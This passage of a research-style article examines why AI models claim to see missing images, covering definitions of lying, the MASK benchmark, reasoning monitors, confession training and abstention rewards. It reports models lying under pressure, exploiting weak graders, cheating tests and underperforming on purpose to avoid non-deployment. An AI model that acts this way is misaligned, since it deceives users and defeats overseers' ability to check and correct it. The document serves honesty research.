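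These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, and in one example it declined to answer a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

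In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model respond. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it did not know. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a sport apparently at random.

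The same thing can happen without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which led the model to guess even though it lacked the answer. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer. They caution that they had to change the features by large amounts and that the circuit they found is incomplete.

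False familiarity might also contribute to mirages. A model has learned a lot about chest X-rays and bus passes in general, and this could lead it to answer questions about a particular X-ray or receipt it was never given. The experiments involved only names in text, so this is a conjecture.

### Decodable, used and reportable

Studies can establish three different things about an internal signal. The signal is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations. The model *uses* it if changing the signal changes the answer. The model can *report* it if its statements about the signal are accurate and change when the signal does.

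Decoding a signal does not show that the model uses it, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final layer's activations for the objects, but replacing those activations did not affect the answer. Replacing the middle layers' activations did, although probes could recover little of the count there. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar result in one language model that inferred how expert its conversation partner was. The inference was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect.

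A model can also use a signal that it hardly reports. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the features that strongly affected refusals changed these answers only slightly. Other signals may fade before they reach the output, as the traces of injected concepts did in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder.

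| Signal | Decodable | Used | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is familiar | Yes | Yes, it affects refusals | Slightly |
| The response is mirage-like | Yes, often only a little better than from the text | Not tested | Not tested |
| The image does not fit the question | Yes | Seldom, in ordinary answers | Yes, by stronger models when asked |

In the last row, models can report something that rarely affects what they do. Miah and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that detected mismatched images with an AUROC of 0.90, while the model's own classifications scored 0.82. The two tests used different sets of images, so the gap is only suggestive. A model might compare the image with the question only when the prompt tells it to, in which case the ordinary run contains less of a signal to report. Either way, a developer who wants a reliable access report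 from a capable model should ask for one explicitly, because the model's confidence in its answer will not provide it.

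## When a false report is a mistake and when it is dishonest

Claude Opus 4.8 could usually recognise a wrong or black image when researchers asked it to, but its ordinary answers often gave no warning. Whether a false report is dishonest depends on what the model represented when it wrote the report and what the report was for. The reply alone is not enough to determine either, so a missing warning does not establish that the model knew about the problem and hid it.

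### Four explanations of one reply

Suppose again that the photo of the bus-pass receipt fails to upload, and the model replies, "I can see on your receipt that the total is 47.10." At least four things could explain this reply.

| Explanation | What the model represents | Why it writes "I can see" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A photo is present | The phrase matches what it represents |
| Indifference | Possibly nothing either way | The phrase suits a question about a receipt |
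| Lie | No photo is present | To make the user believe it read one |
| Playing along | No photo is present | It treats the user's assumption as part of the task |

An honest mistake is most plausible when the prompt is misleading. For example, Asadi and colleagues added a line stating that there was one attachment, and a model that relied on it would be making an understandable error about its context.

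Playing along can be harmless. A developer designing a receipt app might send the same message without a photo to get sample text, and nobody would be deceived. But the user with the bus pass has not agreed to pretend anything, so if the model plays along with "this receipt", the user ends up with the same false belief a lie would have produced.

### Indifference to whether there is a photo

The idea of indifference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues in *On Bullshit* (2005) that liars must think they know the truth, because they are trying to lead someone away from it. Bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose and do not care whether it is true.

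Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is defective only in how it was made. The lucky guess of 47.10 fits this description. Frankfurt also says that a liar inserts a particular falsehood among truths, while a bullshitter is prepared to fake the context too. Faking the context resembles the false "epistemic frame" of a mirage, though Asadi and colleagues do not accuse models of lying and do not settle what internal mechanism is responsible.

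Frankfurt's bullshitters hide their lack of interest in whether their statements are true. A language model may have no such attitude to hide. *The Polite Liar* (2025) instead places the indifference in the process that produces the text. It describes a system's output as "bullshit without bullshitter" if the system is rewarded for sounding convincing and not for being accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats models as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions, which researchers infer from how a model represents facts and which outcomes it favours.

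Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had a table that either showed whether the cheapest product had the feature or left the entry blank. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here rewarded the model for satisfying users immediately. After RLHF, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the entry was blank, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the product lacked the feature.

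The blank entry is the closer parallel to a failed upload, because the information the user wants is missing from the context and the model supplies it anyway. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. The experiment shows that training can produce this indifference, but not how common the indifference is in current models, which developers train with more varied rewards.

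To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues propose a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(*p*, *y*)|

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to a statement when asked about it separately, *y* is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. An index near 0 means that its claims depend closely on its beliefs, with *r* near +1 if the model is sincere, even if its beliefs are wrong, and near −1 if it systematically asserts the opposite of what it believes.

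The index could be adapted to access reports. Suppose a model handles 50 requests with a photo attached and 50 where the upload failed. Asked neutrally, it puts the probability of an attached photo at 0.9 when there is one and 0.1 when there is not. In its replies, it claims to see a photo in all 50 requests that have one and in 30 of the 50 that don't. The correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 0.5, and so is the index. But the index would be the same whether the 30 false claims were lies or careless phrases. If the model claimed to see a photo every time, its claim, *y*, would never vary and the index would be undefined.

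A speaker can also lie while being indifferent to the truth. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, note that Frankfurt later accepted this, giving the example of advertisers who don't care what the truth is but happen to know that their claims are false. Stokke and Fallis explore a test for such cases, in which speakers are not guided by the truth if they would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not they believed it. A patriotic orator who tells a story about George Washington to look patriotic would tell it for that reason even if he didn't believe it. Someone who invents a dinner with his mother to escape an invitation is different, since he would mention a real dinner because it was real.

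To apply this test to a model, a researcher has to change what the model believes about the photo. Telling the model that the upload failed is more informative than only removing the photo, since a model that mistakenly represents a photo as present would still write "I can see" after the removal. If the model then reports that it has no photo, its report of what it can see responds to the truth, at least when someone points it out. If it still claims to see the receipt, an honest mistake becomes unlikely, but the researcher would have to know the model's reasons to distinguish a lie from indifference to the truth.

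### The argument that the reply is a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. Applied to the receipt, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model has a belief about whether a photo is attached.
2. That belief contradicts "I can see on your receipt".
3. The model means the user to take the reply as true.
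4. The reply is therefore a lie.

The main objection to the opening premise is that language models may not have beliefs at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or intentions, or can make assertions. Ren and colleagues use a working definition, counting an answer as a belief if the model gives it without pressure to lie and answers related questions consistently. They found that larger models pass such consistency checks more often. Williams and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein that an internal state is more belief-like the better it meets certain criteria. Under their proposal, information that a probe can read does not qualify unless the model uses it.

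These replies work better for facts about the world than for facts about the context. A model may use its information about France consistently across thousands of questions and still have no settled state about whether a photo arrived. It might work that out only when asked. In that case, its earlier report didn't contradict a belief, even if the model later answers correctly when asked whether the photo arrived.

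Another response is to define deception without referring to the model's beliefs. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available in the training data or the context, and misleading a trusting recipient would help the model carry out its instructions. This makes deception easier to identify from outside the model. But Williams and colleagues point out that anyone hoping to detect deception from a model's internals needs a richer definition that includes internal states.

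The premise that the belief contradicts the report is also open to doubt, because researchers usually establish the belief in one conversation and the report in another, and the wording of a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then hard to talk out of this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the original prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. The words "this receipt" might likewise lead a model to believe that a receipt is present, which would make its reply a mistake.

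A researcher could check whether the model believes there is a photo by giving it another task in the same conversation that depends on the photo, such as forwarding it to an accountant. If the model then finds nothing to forward, it probably didn't believe there was a photo. The check is imperfect because a model that was lying might keep up the lie during this task.

Intent is the hardest premise to establish. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A model that learned in training that answers starting with "I can see" tend to be rated well would be like the dog.

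Researchers can test for intent by varying what the listener knows. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Similarly, a researcher could add a line to the user's message saying that the user is looking at the upload log. A model that claimed to see photos only when the user couldn't check would be much harder to excuse than one that made the claim to everybody. But a single test could mislead, since mentioning the log might prompt the model to check for a photo.

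### Asking directly and asking indirectly

The simplest practical test compares a model's answers to two questions about the same thing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes using this test on invented concepts and nonexistent research. Researchers first asked whether the thing existed, then asked a question that assumed it did, such as how people typically apply it. If a model rejected the premise when asked directly but accepted it in the indirect question, they counted it as "dishonest for the purposes of this evaluation". Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models they compared.

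The same method would work for the receipt. A researcher would ask "Is an image attached?" in one conversation and "What is the total on this receipt?" in another, so that neither answer could influence the other.

| Direct question | Question that assumes a photo | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Reports that no photo arrived | The model is honest in both |
| "No" | "I can see that the total is 47.10" | Lie, indifference, playing along, or a belief that the wording changed |
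| "Yes" | "I can see that the total is 47.10" | Honest mistake, a habit of answering "yes", or a lie in both |

The middle row proves that the model can detect a missing photo. This is useful to a developer, because the remaining problem is getting the model to do so unprompted. The row doesn't prove that the model had noticed the photo was missing when it answered the indirect question. Anthropic describes inconsistency as telling users what they seem to want instead of what the model believes. That is one possible cause, but a model that never checked whether there was a photo would get the same score.

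### MASK and the effect of pressure

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, adds a reason to lie. It has about 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition with a known answer, and the test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide.
2. Neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the model's answers fit together.
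3. A judge model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, so a model that sincerely repeats a false belief is inaccurate but not dishonest. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies either. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. Anthropic later reported high honesty rates for Mythos Preview and found that Opus 4.6 was slightly more likely than Mythos Preview to give in to pressure.

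Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not check each reply for it. Smith and colleagues think that many of the models may have been playing a role. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with false assurances, but it also described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. The question may have suggested that the scenarios were artificial, but Gemini wrote those descriptions before it was asked.

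Ren and colleagues have some evidence that points towards dishonesty. They followed up GPT-4o's replies with a message designed to remove the pressure and asked whether its earlier statement had been true. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that GPT-4o could recognise its statements as false. The result is weaker evidence that the model had meant to deceive, because it could have checked the earlier text against its knowledge, as any reader could.

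One group of MASK prompts is close to a test of perceptual reports. The system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains in its summary of the benchmark that these prompts have no questions to elicit the model's belief because the facts are already in the context. Omitting those questions is risky, since models sometimes overlook or overrule what their context contains. A version for receipts should therefore ask for the total neutrally before counting a wrong total as a lie. To test access reports, the proposition would have to be "a photo is attached", because in a test that compared only totals, the lucky guess of 47.10 would match the model's belief about the fare.

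### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and this text can reveal a conflict directly. Smith and colleagues accept that a case is usually clear if the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive.

OpenAI uses this kind of comparison to define deception. It counts a response as deceptive if the response misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions the model took. The definition doesn't require showing what the model believed or intended. When OpenAI ran a monitor over the reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. These rates are far lower than in OpenAI's test with missing charts, where every question was unanswerable.

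On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision) and that it caught 84% of the deceptive responses (its recall). Precision depends on how common deception is, so the 81% may not hold for ordinary conversations. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses, nearly half of the 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking responses it flagged would be false alarms. The totals also include minor kinds of deception, such as leaving out citations that the system prompt required, often when there was nothing relevant to cite, so they don't measure how often models claim to have seen missing images.

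OpenAI has since used the same categories to check a later model, as described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had the new one write the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. They also tested whether the model could control its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. It succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, which suggests that it would struggle to disguise its reasoning on purpose.

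A model's reasoning can fail to show whether a false report is dishonest, even when the model disguises nothing. Asadi and colleagues found that models without an image often describe, in their reasoning, a picture from which their answer would follow. A monitor would find no admission in such reasoning. The description may be a sincere mistake, or it may be a longer form of the habit of writing "I can see". Measuring directly whether the model represents a photo as present would help to decide, but the probes that Ben-Levi and colleagues trained predict a label based on behaviour, not a belief about the photo.

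### One transcript under different definitions

Suppose that after the failed upload, the model notes in its private reasoning that no image came through and that a monthly pass usually costs 47.10. It then tells the user, "I can see on your receipt that the total is 47.10." Published definitions differ on how to classify this invented example. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

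| Definition | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deception | The reasoning takes the figure from the usual fare, but the reply credits the receipt |
| Asadi and colleagues | Mirage | The reply describes a missing image without any sign of doubt |
| Ren and colleagues | Probably a lie | The reasoning contradicts the reply, but neutral questions should confirm the belief, and the intent is assumed |
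| Anthropic, paired questions | Undecided | Nobody has asked directly whether an image is attached |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* | Undecided | The model may have written "I can see" out of habit |
| *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* | Depends on the instructions | Misleading the user would have to help the model carry them out |
| Smith and colleagues, strategic deception | Undecided | One reply does not show that the model chose its words for their effect on the user |
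| Frankfurt, bullshit | Undecided | The model may or may not have cared whether the claim was true |

If the reasoning had instead described a creased receipt with 47.10 at the bottom, the reply would still be a mirage. It would probably no longer be a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition, because the evidence would suggest that the model took the photo to be there. OpenAI's definition would be hard to apply. The reply would match the reasoning, so it would be deceptive only if "I can see" misrepresents an action, and it is unclear whether OpenAI counts looking at an image as an action.

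When a model describes a photo that failed to upload, it misleads the user whether or not it noticed the failure, and the user has the same reason to want a warning. The developer's fix, however, depends on which happened. If the model took the photo to be present, it has to get better at detecting what is in its context. If it had already noted the failed upload, rewarding it for admitting missing inputs could make it more likely to mention the failure.

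## Training models to say what they did not see

Training can reward a model for admitting that a photo is missing, but many of the model's other rewards depend on correct answers. A grader who checks only the answer gives a lucky guess full marks, which can encourage the model to guess instead of admitting that it saw no photo.

### What a guess earns

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse this incentive. Under the usual scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's guess is right with probability *p*, the expected rewards are

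guess: *p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *p*

abstain: 0

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected reward for guessing becomes

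*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula).

Suppose the bus-pass photo fails to upload and the model remembers a fare. The table gives the expected rewards for two levels of certainty about that fare.

| Chance that the remembered fare is right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty | Abstain |
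|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |

The penalty discourages uncertain guesses but not confident ones. A model that is 95% sure of the fare still does well by writing "I can see on your receipt that the total is 47.10", because the rule scores only the figure. It would score the same if it wrote that no photo arrived and that a monthly pass usually costs 47.10, provided the grader accepts a figure given that way. Both rules can penalise a model for withholding an answer, but neither rewards a true account of the source more than a false one.

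*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related approach, rewarding the model for saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining *a*, guessing scores higher on average only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *a*. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. But this reward also depends on how sure the model is of its answer, so it has the same gap.

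Ordinary training on images has a similar weakness. Ahmed and colleagues calculate how much a model loses by ignoring the image completely. Training minimises a loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

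Here *H* is the uncertainty about the answer *A*, first given only the question *Q* and then given the image *V* as well. The difference, *I*, is the information the image adds. If nearly every receipt in the training data showed the usual fare, *I* would be close to zero, and training would do little to teach the model to use the image.

### Removing the input and rewarding the admission

To reward a true access report, a developer has to know whether the input was there. The simplest way to know is to remove it. For gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. There were three kinds:

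- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not overcome, such as missing network access or hardware.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes.
- Requests from which OpenAI had removed important content, such as the image that a question was about.

If a model earns the reward in these tasks only by admitting that it did not see what it was asked about, a lucky guess earns nothing. A penalty for wrong answers would not deter such guesses as well, because it does not apply when the guess is right.

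Gpt-5-thinking became much less likely to answer questions about missing charts. On coding tasks with obstacles, OpenAI classified 17% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3, and the rate fell for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable questions. Gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. The gain may be smaller because those questions are less like the training tasks, but failing to abstain on an ambiguous question is also a different fault from inventing a result.

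The AbstentionBench figures do not count needless refusals, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the scoring of the answer alone and adds a second output:

1. The model answers the user, and the developer rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
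3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that fools the first grader can therefore keep that grader's reward and earn another by admitting what it did. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, which could mislead a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not followed the instruction.

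In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect the second output, the confession, to be more honest than the first. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. When it confesses, it could also try to deceive the grader that scores the confession, again with a 50% chance of success. But it can easily show how it cheated, so if the grader accepts a true admission more than half the time, admitting it earns more reward on average than lying.

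The researchers tested this by using the same weak grader for the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all its failures to follow instructions.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a trained version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all runs, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half the runs, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

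### When the model does not know that it guessed

Nearly all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Undetected mistakes matter for perceptual reports because a model may have no sign that it guessed a total.

After a failed upload, a judge that checks the context can see that there is no photo and mark down a confession that mentions one. Judging is harder when the photo is present but the figure comes from the model's prior. If the receipt shows 47.10, the model answers 47.10 and its confession says the figure came from the receipt, the judge has no evidence that the confession is false. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe mirages that occur with an image present as invisible from outside the model.

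OpenAI sees an advantage in the judge not needing an independent record of what the model did, because the model has to support its confession with evidence. But a model can provide that evidence for a source report even if the report is false, since the receipt shows 47.10 either way. A comment on LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, makes this objection more generally, arguing that if a model confesses that everything is fine, checking the confession is as hard as checking the answer.

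Two follow-up results also suggest that models are better at confessing what they did than why they did it. Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour, but one test of deliberate underperformance seemed to show the opposite. Most of the apparent failures were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to keep its score below 50%. The prompt had told it that it would not be put into use if it scored above that.

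They also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether something such as a hint had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues consider some of these tests a poor match for confessions, because following a hint isn't wrongdoing. But a source report is a claim about what influenced an answer, so these tests are closer to the receipt problem than tests of cheating are.

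A confession might still do better than an outside judge, because the confessing model can use attention to read its own activations from when it answered. Those activations may include the kind of trace that Afendulev and colleagues found in the KV cache. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. They also warn that a model may confess only to what the form asks about. A developer who wants the model to report its sources should therefore add a question about which statements came from the image.

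### Training models to rely more on the image

A developer can try to make a model guess less instead of teaching it to admit that it guessed. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, built a benchmark of 540 images with four versions of the question for each. A model wrote the hardest version from the image alone, so that the wording would reveal little about the answer. Six open models answered only about 1% to 9% of the benchmark's questions correctly without the images.

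They then trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one for each type of question, using reinforcement learning on 440 of the images. The training rewarded correct answers in the right format and left the vision encoder unchanged. On the other 100 images, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points. On 200 questions from unrelated sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

Rewarding correct answers can encourage a model to read the image here because guessing almost never works. In Ahmed and colleagues' terms, the image adds a lot of information beyond what the question provides. The same reward would do less to encourage reading the image if the questions were easy to guess.

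It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better use of images. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement on their own benchmark may come from formatting. Better reasoning could also raise accuracy on both sets. They tested six other models without images, but not the trained versions. Running the trained versions without images, or with the relevant detail changed, would show more directly how much they rely on the image.

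Even if the training made every model look more carefully, it would not teach them to say when they had not looked. Suppose a model writes "I read it on your receipt" in every reply, and training raises the number of answers based on the receipt from 60 in 100 to 90. The claim is then true more often, but the model still makes it in the other ten cases, and the user cannot tell which ones they are. If an upload fails, the model may make the same claim.

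Ahmed and colleagues show mathematically why training of this kind can leave missing images untouched. They define the advantage that an image *v* gives to an answer *a* as

advantage(*v*) = log p(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log p(*a* | *q*, blank)

One way to train a model to use images is to reward it when the right image has a greater advantage than several wrong ones. An image's advantage is the model's score with that image minus its score with a blank one. The blank-image score is the same for every image, so it cancels when the advantages are compared, and the training doesn't teach the model how to respond to a blank image. To check this, Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with this comparison, and it produced mirages nearly as often as before.

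### Matched pairs and false denials

The full method therefore adds examples in which the model should decline. Each of 3,000 training questions appears four times, once each with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct, and otherwise to say that the image is blank or does not show what the question asks about. Because the wording of the question never changes, it does not indicate which response is right.

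Ahmed and colleagues applied the method to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. On black and wrong images, the original models produced mirages 45% to 88% of the time, and the trained ones 3% to 18%. Mirages about black images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field, where a model has to detect, for example, that a chest X-ray is not the one the question is about. Training on examples of refusals without the altered images did not have this effect.

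The drawback is that the trained models sometimes decline to answer about a correct image. In four runs with the same model and method, this happened with 3.5% to 25% of correct images. This variation is troubling because only the random seed differed between runs.

A model that says "No photo arrived" after a successful upload makes a false access report, just as it does when it claims to see a receipt that failed to upload. These false denials are a particular problem when missing inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uploads fail and a model notices all ten. If it also says that 3.5% of the 990 photos that arrived are missing, it issues about 35 false denials, and only 22% of its warnings are correct. If it does so for 25% of them, it issues about 248 false denials, and only 4% of its warnings are correct. Users would soon learn to ignore the warning.

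Tests of missing inputs need matched pairs: the same request once with the input and once without it. A strict test would count a pair as passed only if the model answers in the first case and reports that the input is missing in the second. A model that always claims to see a photo would score zero, as would one that always denies seeing one. The rest of the request has to be identical, including any line that states the number of attachments, or the model could pass by detecting the difference in wording.

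### Whether the training carries over

Even with matched pairs, a model may have learned the format of the test. Ahmed and colleagues used a black rectangle as the missing image, which still produces image embeddings, unlike a failed upload. A model could learn to give a particular reply to black rectangles without learning to check whether an image is there.

There is some evidence that the effect extends beyond the training data. On MMStar, a benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues did not use in training, mirages fell from 38% to 5.2%, and accuracy on correct images stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The method also reduced mirages in each of ten fields when they left that field out of training. These tests changed the questions and subjects, but a document with a missing page or a tool that returns nothing differs more from the training examples.

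Research on other behaviour suggests that this training may not generalize well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases much like one test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the situations were very different. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Similarly, one model trained to report injected concepts missed most of those that researchers made by unfamiliar methods.

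For perceptual reports, this suggests varying which kind of input is missing and how it goes missing, and keeping some kinds out of training for the final test. Explaining to models why falsely saying "I can see" misleads people might also help, but the results in *Teaching Claude Why* concern other kinds of misconduct.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than the earlier GPT-5.2 in a test of health conversations. It was more precise when it had enough information, but worse at asking for information that might be missing. The test measured questions to the user, not claims about images, but it involves the same trade-off between answering too readily and asking too often.

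### Rerunning the question without the input

An outside check, such as rerunning the question without the input, does not depend on the model's account. The cardiac system that Asadi and colleagues cite uses this check on electrocardiograms, ultrasound and magnetic resonance images. Its documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes three steps:

1. Rephrase the question three times, send each version to the model separately, and compare the answers.
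2. Send the question without the image. If the model gives a similarly confident answer, flag a possible mirage.
3. Compute a confidence score from the agreement in step 1 and the difference between the answers with and without the image. If the score is low, decline to answer or add a warning.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues report that the system's models on their own produce mirages about as often as leading general models, so training on cardiac images does not explain the difference. The mirage rate does not measure how many sound readings the check held back, although diagnostic accuracy did not fall.

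The check needs at least four calls to the model instead of the usual one. The calls can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait four times as long, but the provider pays for all of them. That may be acceptable for a diagnosis from a 3-billion-parameter model, but it would be expensive for a large model that reads hundreds of pages or an agent that opens a new file every few seconds.

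More seriously, the check also flags careful readings when the input matches what the model already expected, as with a receipt that shows the usual fare. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with the images and 47.9% without them, so it must have answered between 23.9% (76.0 + 47.9 − 100) and 47.9% of the questions correctly both times. A check that flagged every unchanged answer would flag all of these, even any that the model had read from the image. They make up between 31% and 63% of its correct answers with the images.

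The check can also miss answers based on prior knowledge. If a model recognises a bus-pass receipt but fills in the total from memory, removing the photo may still change its answer, because the model can no longer identify the type of pass the user bought. The answer then passes the check even though the model never read the total.

A model trained to admit that an image is missing will decline to answer in the run without the photo, so its two replies will differ even if it ignored the photo when it had one. Telling it to guess would produce a figure to compare, but Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered differently when told to guess. Changing the total in the photo instead of removing the photo avoids this problem, although the software would first have to find the total.

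| What happened | Model trained to admit missing inputs | Rerun without the photo |
|---|---|---|
| The upload failed | Can report it | Flags the answer if the model guesses both times |
| The photo arrived, but the total came from the prior | Has not learned to report this | Flags the answer if the model gives the same figure again |
| The model read the total, which is the usual fare | Usually answers, with some false denials | May flag a sound answer |
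| The model read the total, which is unusual | Usually answers, with some false denials | Usually passes the answer |

Ahmed and colleagues compared their training with several detectors and special prompts, adjusting the methods so that they all rejected the same number of correct images. The trained model kept more of its accuracy than any of the alternatives. But the tests used black images and wrong images, so they do not cover the second row.

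Developers could also do the reruns during training instead of at every request. They could change the totals on thousands of receipts and record whether the model's answers changed. The results would give them labels for the model's reports of its sources, which the judge of a confession lacks. A model trained on those labels might still learn only that round or familiar figures usually come from memory. To detect this, a test would have to include pairs of cases with the same figure, where it came from the receipt in one case and from the model's own knowledge in the other.
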